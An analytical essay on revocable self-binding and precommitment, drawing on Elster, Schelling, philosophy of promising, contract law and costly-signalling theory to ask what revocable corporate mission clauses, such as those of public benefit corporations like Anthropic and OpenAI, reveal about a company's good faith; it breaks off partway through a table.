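# Revocable self-binding and precommitment as evidence of corporate good faith

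## What is self-binding, and why does it matter if a company can undo it?

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to make a later choice impossible, harder or less attractive. The usual example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear them and survive. On the goddess Circe's advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast. She also advises that they add more rope if he begs them to free him.

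A company can bind itself by writing a public mission into its founding document, or by letting outsiders choose some of its directors, so that whoever runs it later will find the mission hard to drop. But under most of these arrangements, somebody, often inside the company, keeps the power to weaken or end them. That makes it hard to know what such a revocable commitment shows about the company's good faith, meaning its sincere intention to keep the commitment and its readiness to act on it.

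### Two reasons to tie one's own hands

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known modern account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He described Ulysses' predicament as "being weak and knowing it". Elster's Ulysses is not fully rational, since a fully rational man would not need to be tied to the mast, but he is not simply ruled by his desires either, because he achieves indirectly what a rational man would achieve directly.

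*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) lists Elster's five conditions for self-binding. First, the person must act at one time to make a particular later decision more likely, so a smoker who throws out the pack qualifies, but one who forgets it at home does not. Second, if the act changes the later options, the new set must not include all the old ones. Third, the act must start a process in the outside world, because resolving harder relies on the same will that has already failed. Fourth, taking the step must be easier than resisting the temptation unaided. Fifth, the act must be something the person does, not something they fail to do.

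Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is best when someone makes it, but that person will want to abandon it when the time comes to act. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) mentions a corporate dining room where people phone in their lunch orders at 9.30, soon after breakfast, and are served only what they ordered. A diner who wants a salad at 9.30 may want pie by noon without having learned anything new.

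*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) explains when people will want to revise their own plans. If people give a future pleasure less weight the further off it is, the weights shift as the date approaches. A plan made in 1956 for dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 will still look best in 1957 only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Anyone else will want to revise it, even if everything turns out as expected. A person who foresees this can choose a plan he will actually follow, or he can precommit, which Strotz thought possible "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self". The early theory therefore already included commitments that penalize a change of mind without ruling it out.

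Someone with no weakness of will may still want to bind himself in order to influence other people. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit won't convince the seller. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Now $16,000 really is his limit, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

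The same logic can reassure people as well as put pressure on them. Textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Schelling describes this right as the power to make a promise. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay.

In its broad sense, a commitment device is any arrangement by which someone binds themselves, such as a locked savings account or a clause in a company's founding document. A device that guards against one's own temptation, such as a dieter's, can work in secret. But if the device is meant to reassure someone else, Schelling considers it a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) uses the term more narrowly, for arrangements that help people carry out their own plans, and excludes those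 meant to influence others.

Bryan and colleagues point out that the terms of an arrangement often do not reveal its purpose, so one has to know the motive. That reason for caution still applies to companies. Founders might adopt a mission clause because they fear what money will do to them, because it helps to recruit idealistic staff and calm regulators, or for both reasons, and an outsider cannot tell which from reading the clause.

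### How a company is put together

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the legal document that its founders file with a state to create it. (The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a statement of principles, not a charter in this sense.) The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and its voting rules. Stockholders own the shares and elect the board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints the chief executive.

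Shares can carry unequal votes. A company can give its founders shares with ten votes each and everyone else shares with one, or let a single class of shares elect certain directors, so the people who put in most of the money may have little say. Many charters also require a supermajority for some decisions, which is a threshold above one half, such as two thirds or 85%. At 85%, anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block a change. The protection this gives depends on who holds the shares, since a group with 90% of the votes can pass a change alone.

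A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects and a stated public purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, argues there that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. A PBC's directors might have had to consider more than the price. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, and in mid-November 2026 each was much larger than any publicly traded PBC.

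### Five questions to put to a revocable commitment

New Year's resolutions and treaties can both be revoked, so calling a commitment "revocable" reveals little about how strong it is. It helps to ask who can undo the commitment, by what vote, how quickly, how publicly, and who would lose what as a result.

Who holds the power to undo a commitment matters because other people can bargain with that person. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The effect of the bet, in Schelling's words, is to "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". The bet holds up well if the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to give way, and better still if the buyer has bet with a dozen people. A company that gives outsiders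 a veto does the same thing, and the strength of that veto depends largely on how independent the outsiders are.

A limit that only a vote can change is harder to escape when the vote cannot happen quickly. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and American negotiators whose limits are set by a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change. The board and Congress keep the power to change these limits but cannot use it soon enough to affect the negotiations.

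Delay also helps against temptation. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, notes that waiting periods and second readings of bills can defeat an impulsive self whose control ends before the delay does. They don't help against a lasting change of mind, and commercial pressure on a company can last for years.

Publicity matters because people can stake their reputation on a commitment only if outsiders can see both what they promised and what they did. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran American aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. Because it had not fixed the base amounts, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so Schelling thought this plan lacked plausibility.

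Mission clauses are prone to the same defect. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. With enough leeway, a company can escape its mission clause by reinterpreting it, without having to repeal it.

Bryan and colleagues place commitments on a spectrum from soft, where failure brings only psychological discomfort, to hard, where it brings a serious penalty. At the hard extreme, the penalty is so severe that breaking the commitment is no longer an option. For companies, it also matters who bears the loss. If dropping a mission enriches the stockholders and harms the public, the loss may be large and still do nothing to restrain the stockholders, who hold the votes.

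The table gives the usual answers for four kinds of commitment, though individual treaties, statutes and charters vary a good deal.

| | A diet | A treaty | A central bank law | A charter clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it? | The dieter | Each member government, for itself | The legislature | Directors and stockholders together |
| By what vote? | None | Whatever that country's own rules require | Often a simple majority | A majority of the votes, or a supermajority if the charter sets one |
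| How fast? | At once | Often months after formal notice | Weeks or months | Days if a few people control the votes, otherwise months |
| How publicly? | Privately, unless friends know | By notice to the other members | In open debate | By a filing with the state, which outsiders may notice late |
| At what cost, to whom? | Health and pride, to the dieter | Lost trust, to the state that leaves; lost protection, to its partners | Possibly higher inflation, to the public | Lost protection, to those the clause served; lost reputation, to the company |

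Of the four commitments in the table, the charter clause varies most in how easily it can be undone, because that depends on who must approve a change. If the founders control both the board and the votes, they can drop the clause almost as easily as someone can drop the diet. If any change needs the consent of an independent body, the clause is harder to undo, more like the bet on the house.

### If they can undo it, have they bound themselves?

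Founders who control everything can undo the limits they place on themselves. Contract law does little to help them make those limits binding. As Schelling wrote, "One may not contract with himself." The person who receives a promise can always cancel it, so someone who makes a promise to himself can cancel it whenever he likes. An American who checks into a residential weight-loss camp cannot legally bind the managers to hold him when he asks to leave. He can agree to pay them only if they keep him there, but they may not lock him in.

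Elster's condition about options seems to support the same conclusion, since the abandoned option remains available. By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had reached that conclusion about constitutions. He doubted that they bind anyone and suspected that, if they do, they mostly bind other people. He argued that an individual can entrust his will to outside institutions, but "there is nothing external to society" except a few international bodies, and even those can only make changing course harder.

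Companies have an advantage over societies in binding themselves, because they operate under courts and statutes that their managers do not control. However, courts enforce the charter as it currently stands, so they help against directors who ignore a clause but not against people who repeal it by the proper procedure.

Rothwell thinks Elster retreated too far from his 1979 view, which counted telling friends that one is giving up cigarettes as a way of binding oneself. The smoker can still smoke afterwards, but not without sarcastic comments. On this view, a revocable commitment binds if it adds a penalty for changing course, and how strongly it binds depends on the size of that penalty.

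That account seems better. It fits Strotz's penalties and Schelling's bet, neither of which makes breaking a commitment impossible, and it treats self-binding as a matter of degree. The founders who can undo their commitment have bound themselves by the embarrassment of a public filing and whatever follows from it, which may be very little.

There is also a case for allowing someone to undo a commitment. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Bryan and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. Whether the contract helps her depends partly on whether she is better informed at home, when she remembers why she is training, or on the road, when she knows how much it hurts. Similarly, directors who want to change a ten-year-old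 mission may be giving in to temptation, or they may have learned something the founders did not know.

### Sincerity, reliance and praise

A commitment might lead other people to believe its maker is sincere, to rely on the maker's future conduct, or to offer moral praise. It can easily earn one of these responses without the others. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence. The prisoner may be sincere, but his promise doesn't help him because neither of them can find a way to hold him to it once he is free. Similarly, founders may be completely sincere about their company's mission clause, but if any later owner can repeal it, outsiders have little to rely on. Conversely, a company that accepts an outside veto only because a regulator insists on one may become quite reliable without becoming any more sincere.

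Praise does not match either of these exactly. Few people would praise a borrower for repaying a loan that the bank deducts from his wages. Someone who keeps an expensive commitment they could have dropped seems to deserve more praise, so revocability can make keeping a commitment more praiseworthy even though it makes the commitment a poor one to rely on. But a company can't earn that credit until it has a reason to drop the commitment. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Before then, a company can claim credit only for making the commitment, and how much it deserves depends on what it gave up to make it.

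## Can you release yourself from your own promise?

Schelling's remark that nobody can contract with himself belongs to an argument at least as old as the seventeenth century. Suppose Ann promises Ben that she will help him move house, and promises herself that she will stop smoking. Only Ben, the promisee, can release her from the first promise. Ann is the promisee of the second, so she can release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. Founders who write a mission into their company's charter and keep enough votes to delete it can likewise release themselves from it, unless they also owe the mission to somebody else.

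### The release argument

In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the law because he can repeal any law that troubles him: "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes concluded that someone with obligations only to himself is not bound by them, because he can cancel them all.

Marcus Singer gave the modern version in 1959. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains, it has three premises, which in Ann's case come to this:

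1. If Ann has a duty to Ben, then Ben has a right against Ann.
2. If Ben has a right against Ann, he can give it up, and that releases her.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

The premises conflict if Ann and Ben are the same person. The first two imply that Ann could release herself from any duty to herself, but the third rules that out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself, and that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing their determination.

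The argument does not apply to duties that merely concern oneself. If Ann promises Ben that she will stop smoking, the promise concerns her own health, but she owes it to Ben and only he can waive it. Similarly, a company may owe it to other people to follow a mission clause that governs only its own conduct.

Most philosophers who believe in duties to oneself deny that a person can waive them. Kantians, for example, think the duty to respect oneself does not come from any agreement, so no agreement can end it. This argument does little to show that people cannot release themselves from their own promises, because promises create the kind of duty people can waive.

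### Bound until released

A defender of promises to oneself does better to attack the third premise. Daniel Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) starts from G. A. Cohen's answer to Hobbes that a sovereign has to obey his own laws until he repeals them. Connie Rosati made the same point about self-promises in 2011. If Ann has promised to help Ben move, he can release her at any moment, but until he does, she has to help. Rosati saw no reason to think differently when the promisor and promisee are the same person.

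Muñoz tests Hobbes's maxim in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means "p is permissible", the maxim becomes:

◊◊p → ◊p

Hobbes's inference needs the principle that if it is permissible to make p permissible, then p is already permissible. Muñoz imagines a state that bans birthday cakes but lets residents petition for an exemption. A resident may petition, and may bake once he is exempt, but it doesn't follow that he may bake without petitioning. So Hobbes cannot infer "is free already" from "could become free" by logic alone.

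A harder objection is that a duty you can waive gives you no reason to do what it requires. If the sovereign has banned littering, he has a reason not to litter while the ban stands, but he can satisfy it just as well by lifting the ban. Muñoz accepts this, and thinks some duties to other people work the same way. Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport and know that she would gladly release you if you phoned. You still owe her the lift, but Muñoz thinks the promise gives you no reason to drive there, only a reason not to leave her stranded without calling. His principle is that the force of a reason against doing something cannot depend on your not doing it.

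Janis Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, replies that this concedes too much. People blame those who fail in their duties, and blame makes no sense if the person had no reason to act otherwise. Schaab's example is Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother has mocked it, and afterwards blames himself. If destroying the picture also waived his duty not to destroy it, he has nothing to blame himself for. Schaab also thinks Muñoz has misdescribed the airport case, since the duty lapses only if the promiser phones. If he stays at home without phoning, he has broken his promise.

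Releasing yourself may also be harder than it looks. Schaab cites Yuliya Kanygina's view that people release themselves only by a decision they endorse on reflection. On this view, a scientist who weighs the risks and then injects herself with an experimental drug has released herself from the duty not to harm herself, but a medical student who does it out of bravado has not. On Schaab's own account, the release must come from the same standpoint as the demand, so a philosopher cannot excuse himself from writing a paper because, as a gamer, he would rather play. Schaab's account seems less secure, because it requires a way to tell which standpoint a person is deciding from.

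Schaab's side of the dispute fits companies better than it fits people. A smoker can release herself from her promise and break it privately and at once, but directors who ignore a clause breach it, even if the stockholders would have repealed it if asked. Muñoz's description still seems right for founders who hold all the votes, though, because the clause gives them a reason only to amend the charter before they abandon the mission.

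### Resolutions

A commitment to oneself might work without creating any debt. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton treats a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. The person owes this resolution to nobody. For Holton, weakness of will means unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the very desires it was supposed to defeat. A man who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps surrendering to rare steak is weak-willed. But someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperate after one, would merely be stubborn to carry on.

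Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, holds that resolutions work by giving people a reason not to reopen the question. He distinguishes two rules about forming intentions. The weaker rule forbids an intention that I expect I ought to reconsider and revise when the time comes. The stronger rule forbids any intention that I would rationally revise if I did reconsider. Someone who resolves to stop smoking may break the stronger rule, because if he reconsidered with a cigarette in front of him, he might rationally decide to smoke. He can still satisfy the weaker rule if he has good reason not to reconsider.

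Holton pairs the intention not to smoke with a second intention to stand by the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can wear down the second just as easily. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes instead that the tempted person should pay attention to his earlier self's disagreement with him. Unlike an individual, a company can get around the objection by giving the job of standing by the mission to people who will not feel the same temptation.

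Holton's account also offers a fair way to judge a board that drops its mission. If the directors give way to the commercial pressure that the founders wrote the clause to resist, they are weak-willed. If they have become convinced that the mission rested on a false belief, they are not weak-willed, unless that conviction is a rationalisation produced by the same pressure. Either way, a failed resolution does not give outsiders grounds to complain that the company broke its word to them.

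### Parfit's young Russian

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case of someone trying to give up the power to release himself from a commitment. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he changes his mind and begs her to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man asking "only as his corrupted later self".

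In Parfit's example, a young socialist signs a document giving away the land he will inherit, and his wife promises not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He inherits, his ideals fade, and he asks. She refuses, and Parfit approves. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that a person's identity over time consists of physical and psychological connections that can be stronger or weaker, and that where they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, and he is no longer there to release her, much as if he had died.

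Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's own principles to argue against him. Parfit also holds that one self cannot commit another by a promise. If so, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has aged too, and if twenty years have made her a new self, she never made the promise. The husband has lost his socialism but kept his memories and the rest of his character, so he presumably keeps some of his entitlement to release her. Beck even suggests that, on Parfit's principles, the change has made her a widow, so she is no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

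These objections seem to me to defeat Parfit's explanation without settling whether the wife should refuse. There is a simpler explanation in which the husband is the same man throughout. Muñoz, drawing on earlier work by Daniel Kading, notes that a promisee might lose the power of release by promising not to use it or by giving it to a third party. The husband did something similar when, as a young man, he told his wife to disregard his later wishes. But a man who can give that instruction can presumably withdraw it, which is the release argument again.

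The document does not have this weakness, because he cannot get the land back without his wife's consent, whatever he now says to her and whatever philosophers think of her promise. In a company, the people who must agree to a change have the wife's role. Their refusal matters only if nobody can make the change without them, and a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can act without the consent of its trustees.

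### When may the later person override the earlier one?

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold them to an earlier decision even if they later object. Psychiatry uses a version called the self-binding directive. King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* describes it as instructions a person writes while well, asking clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during future episodes of severe illness.

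People want these directives because ordinary compulsory treatment often comes too late. The law generally allows it only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, but Matthé Scholten, quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2023), points out that social and financial damage often happens earlier. Someone with bipolar disorder may spend a great deal of money during a manic episode well before she meets the legal test.

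Which self should prevail is usually decided by whether the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and weigh the relevant information. She can change or revoke the directive while she has capacity, but her earlier instructions stand once the illness has taken it away. The case is harder when she refuses treatment but can still pass a capacity test. Some ethicists would enforce the directive even then, arguing that she has to live with the consequences and should be able to shape her life over time. Others insist that she must remain free to change her mind.

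Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, call these directives ethically controversial, and many disability-rights advocates regard involuntary treatment as a violation of human rights in itself. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked British patients about the directives. The answers challenge the advocates' view, because it is harder to call the practice mere coercion when patients ask for the power to bind themselves.

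This argument doesn't help the Russian, because middle-aged conservatism is not mania and he can understand what he is asking for. Directors who want to abandon a mission are usually competent too, but founders distrust them because they may stand to gain. A psychiatrist can assess a patient without profiting from the result. A company that wants to use the same argument needs someone equally disinterested to judge whether its directors have learned something or given in.

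### Who received the company's promise?

Philosophers disagree about what a promisee receives, and so about who counts as one. H. L. A. Hart and David Owens hold that a promise transfers authority. If I promise you a lift home, you gain the right to decide whether I must drive you, including the power to release me. T. M. Scanlon instead bases the duty to keep a promise on the expectations the promisor creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives his principle in full. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it. A intends to give that assurance and has good reason to think he has done so, and all this is common knowledge between them. Then, without some special justification, A must do it unless B consents to his not doing it.

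The release argument applies almost unchanged when a company makes a promise to itself. Rousseau thought a citizen could owe duties to the sovereign people he belonged to, but that the sovereign could owe none to itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*. Similarly, a single director can owe the company a duty to follow its charter, but the board and stockholders acting together can end any such duty to themselves by amending the charter.

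Investors are separate from the company and paid for their shares, so the company can make promises to them. But many of them would make more money without the mission, and they will readily release the company from its promise. An investor who bought shares because of the mission has a stronger complaint, though he bought them under a charter that lets a majority overrule him.

Donors and staff have a better claim. Someone who gave money for a stated purpose, or took a lower salary to work towards it, never authorised the stockholders to waive her claim. Unless she agreed to different terms, the company needs her consent to be released from its promise.

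The people whom the mission is supposed to protect may never have dealt with the company. Suppose a chemical firm assures a town downstream that it will not discharge waste into the river. The townspeople want this assurance, and they drop their campaign for a new law because of it. Later the firm's stockholders vote to allow the discharge. Their vote may make the discharge permissible under the firm's charter, but on Scanlon's theory it cannot release the firm from its assurance, because the firm created the town's expectation and only the town can consent to having it disappointed.

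A company might answer that its promise was conditional. If the firm had told the town that it would keep the river clean unless its stockholders voted otherwise, such a vote would end the commitment under its own terms. This answer is good if the company made the condition plain, but poor if executives called the mission permanent in speeches and disclosed the amendment rule only in the charter, because Scanlon's principle concerns what the company led people to expect.

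Even a plain right to withdraw can carry duties. Seana Shiffrin observes that someone who lets a worker into her apartment may later revoke the permission, but has to tell him. By the same reasoning, a company that reserves a right to drop its mission must warn those who rely on it.

### The public never accepted

Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift: the other person must accept it, or at least not reject it. Most of the public has never heard of any company's mission clause, so it is hard to say that they accepted one. This is also a serious problem for Scanlon's theory, because his principle requires both sides to know what is going on. It also counts against Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a promise is an invitation to rely, where relying means planning around the promised act. The townspeople who dropped their campaign relied on the firm, but people who had never heard of it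 did not.

Philosophers have tried to loosen the acceptance requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hallie Liberto's argument that acceptance can come after the promise already binds, which would cover people who are absent or not yet identified. Albrecht proposes that a promisor can accept on someone else's behalf if he is already responsible for that person, as when a parent promises a small child a good education. Applying this to companies is risky, because a company that can accept its own promise on the public's behalf may claim that it can also release itself on the public's behalf. An independent body would be a much better proxy for the public.

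Kyle Fruh thinks an oath creates an obligation that the swearer owes to nobody in particular. A public mission resembles an oath of office more than a private deal. Without a promisee, nobody can release the swearer, so this defence makes the obligation harder to cancel. It also makes the obligation harder to enforce, because nobody has a special right to demand performance.

On balance, a company's mission can be a promise to people who know of it and have relied on it, and the requirement that they accept the promise is no great obstacle. The case for a promise to anyone else is weak. Under the authority theory, the public's claim is weaker still, because a typical charter gives the public no right to decide anything. A company can therefore encourage the public to count on its mission while leaving all authority over it with directors and stockholders. Strangers still have claims against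 a company's dangerous conduct, whether or not anyone promised them anything.

### Illusory promises

Hobbes's problem also arises in contract law. English and American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange, called consideration, which can itself be a promise. An illusory promise is worded as a promise but leaves the speaker free to do as he likes. It is not consideration because he has given up nothing, so he usually cannot enforce the other side's promise to him.

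In *Strong v. Sheffield*, which New York's highest court decided in 1895, a man owed Strong money and his wife guaranteed the debt. In return, Strong said he would hold the note until he wanted his money, and he waited about two years before demanding payment. The court held that the wife owed him nothing, because his words had left him free to demand payment the next day. The two-year wait made no difference because he had never agreed to it.

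A power to cancel does not make a promise illusory if using it takes time or depends on something outside the promisor's control. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco* (1975), a gas company could end a propane supply agreement but its supplier could not. The gas company had to wait at least until the end of the first year and give thirty days' notice, and a federal appeals court held the supplier to the deal. A buyer who promises to purchase a house if a bank will lend him the money has also made a real promise, because he cannot get out of it just by changing his mind. Courts often add a duty of good faith, so someone who may cancel if dissatisfied must be honestly dissatisfied.

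The doctrine governs bargains, and most mission clauses are not bargains with the public. The eighteenth-century jurist Pothier, whose definition of a contract *The Bargain* quotes, thought that even a one-sided contract needs a second party to receive the promise. Still, the courts' distinction carries over to revocable missions. Founders who can delete a mission clause in an afternoon, without penalty, have given the public almost nothing, just as Strong gave the debtor's wife almost nothing. If they must first give notice or get an outsider's consent, they have given up something, but the courts' test is so easy to pass that a clause can meet it and still offer very little protection.

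## What does a commitment reveal about the one who makes it?

Outsiders can learn from a commitment even if they can't enforce it. If only a sincere company would make the commitment, then a company that makes it is probably sincere, but outsiders learn nothing if an insincere company would make it just as readily. Economists call an action that conveys information in this way a signal. A costly signal works because an insincere company would lose too much by sending it.

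### Why cost can separate the sincere from the rest

The economist Michael Spence explained the idea in 1973 using the example of job applicants. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be very productive. In Spence's simplest example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

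Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that qualifying raises a worker's wage by 1. The more productive workers qualify because it costs them only 0.75, while the less productive workers don't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can therefore correctly identify the more productive workers by their education, even though Spence assumed that education adds nothing to productivity, as the political scientist Quek points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). The requirement must be between 1 and 2 units, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

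People can also differ in how much they want the result. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* gives the example of economic sanctions, which hurt the country that imposes them. A government that cares little about the dispute won't accept that loss, so one that imposes sanctions probably cares.

The expense of a commitment alone proves little about the company making it. A law firm charges the same fee to draft a mission clause for a sincere company as for an opportunist, which wants the clause's benefits but intends to drop it once dropping it becomes profitable. The fee distinguishes the two only if the clause is worth more to the sincere company. It may not be, since an opportunist also gains from idealistic recruits and less vigilant regulators.

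### Sinking costs and tying hands

Governments in a crisis face the same problem as employers, because a state that would fight over a territory and one that would not can make the same threat. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning.

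Schelling's house buyer tied his hands by arranging to forfeit $5,000 if he paid more than $16,000. If he had instead burned $5,000 in front of the seller, he would have sunk a cost. The seller might have been impressed, but the buyer would still have been willing to pay up to $20,000 for the house.

A stripped-down version of Fearon's game shows the same difference. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, and only the defender knows how willing he is to fight for it. He chooses a signal of size *m*. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if he does, the defender fights or backs down. Let *v* be the value to the defender of keeping the prize unchallenged, and *w* the value to him of fighting, which may be negative. His payoffs are:

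| | Sunk cost | Tied hands |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | *v* − *m* | *v* |
| Challenge, and he fights | *w* − *m* | *w* |
| Challenge, and he backs down | −*m* | −*m* |

With a sunk cost, the defender loses *m* whatever happens, so he fights if *w*, the value he places on war, is above zero, as he would have without the signal. With tied hands, he loses *m* only if he backs down, so he fights if *w* is above −*m*. A leader who values war at −3 would ordinarily back down and get zero. If he has committed himself so that backing down gets him −5, he fights, because −3 is better than −5.

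Fearon found that leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal when both sides play their best strategies, and that they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. This is partly because, as the top row of the table shows, leaders lose nothing by tying their hands if the signal works, but they bear a sunk cost either way. However, tying hands carries a greater risk of war, because some challengers will press on regardless and face leaders who could once have backed down but no longer can.

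Other work complicates both results. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because the troops cost money whatever happens and improve the chance of winning. In that model, bluffing becomes possible again. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* reports that a country whose leaders would lose more by backing down starts more disputes, since it can expect to stand firm, but its opponents start fewer, and the net effect worldwide is more peace.

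Tied hands can force a company to continue a policy that everyone now thinks mistaken, much as they can force a state into an unwanted war. This is one reason to want an escape clause. But only tied hands offer any protection later on. A sunk cost, such as a fee the founders paid to a law firm, does not restrain the directors ten years afterwards. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying a distinction between commitment and signalling that scholars had often muddled. In those terms, a sunk cost can only signal, but tied hands can both signal and commit.

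### Do audiences punish broken commitments?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic penalty a leader faces for making a threat and then backing down. A company that stakes its reputation on a mission relies on a similar penalty, imposed by customers, staff and investors instead of voters. Audience costs are hard to observe in the historical record because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid incurring it.

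Tomz (2007) used survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back, but did nothing when they carried on. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the invasion went ahead without American resistance in both versions. The difference was larger if the president had escalated further before giving up.

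In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and found much less evidence of audience costs. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People did care about their country's reputation and honour, but largely regardless of whether the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that faced democratic threats also didn't reason about them in the way the theory requires. Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek quotes, likewise found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

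Part of the gap may come from the comparison Tomz made. The president who makes an empty threat has both threatened force and broken his word, while the one who stays out has done neither. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separated the two effects by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Comparing him with the one who stays out gives the penalty for belligerence, and comparing him with the one who backs down gives the penalty for inconsistency.

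On a seven-point scale, belligerence lowered the president's approval by 0.56 points and inconsistency lowered it by 0.80. So about two fifths of the total 1.36-point drop had nothing to do with him breaking his word. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency.

*The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, a later replication in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, supports the penalty for inconsistency. Leaders who backed down after a threat were rated an average of 0.85 points lower than those who carried it out, and they were rated lower in all seven countries. The effect of belligerence varied so much between countries that the average, a gain of 0.19 points, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Belligerence lowered ratings by 0.55 points in Israel and raised them by 1.44 in Nigeria.

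The same replication also suggests a way to reconcile the experiments with the history. Its estimates imply that the least hawkish respondents mark a leader down by about 0.4 points for inconsistency, and the most hawkish by about 1.35. Even people who dislike force mind a broken threat a little, but those who wanted the leader to carry it out mind most.

A mission lock, any legal arrangement that holds a company to its stated purpose, is a promise of restraint rather than a threat. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) argues that a public that punishes inconsistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Even if that is right, a company's audience is divided. Staff who joined for the mission may be furious when the company abandons it, while investors who always thought it a waste of money will be pleased. Survey respondents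 also give up nothing by disapproving, whereas an angry employee has to resign, or threaten to, before the company loses much.

### Costs that come later and costs that come back

Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what he does next. The sender incurs a sunk cost now, whatever he does next. With tied hands, he incurs the cost later, and only if he backs down. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal, two of which researchers had not studied separately. The company examples in the table are new.

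| | The sender pays whatever he does next | The cost depends on what he does next |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: founders give shares to a charity | Reducible costs: a company builds a testing laboratory that pays for itself only if it keeps its mission |
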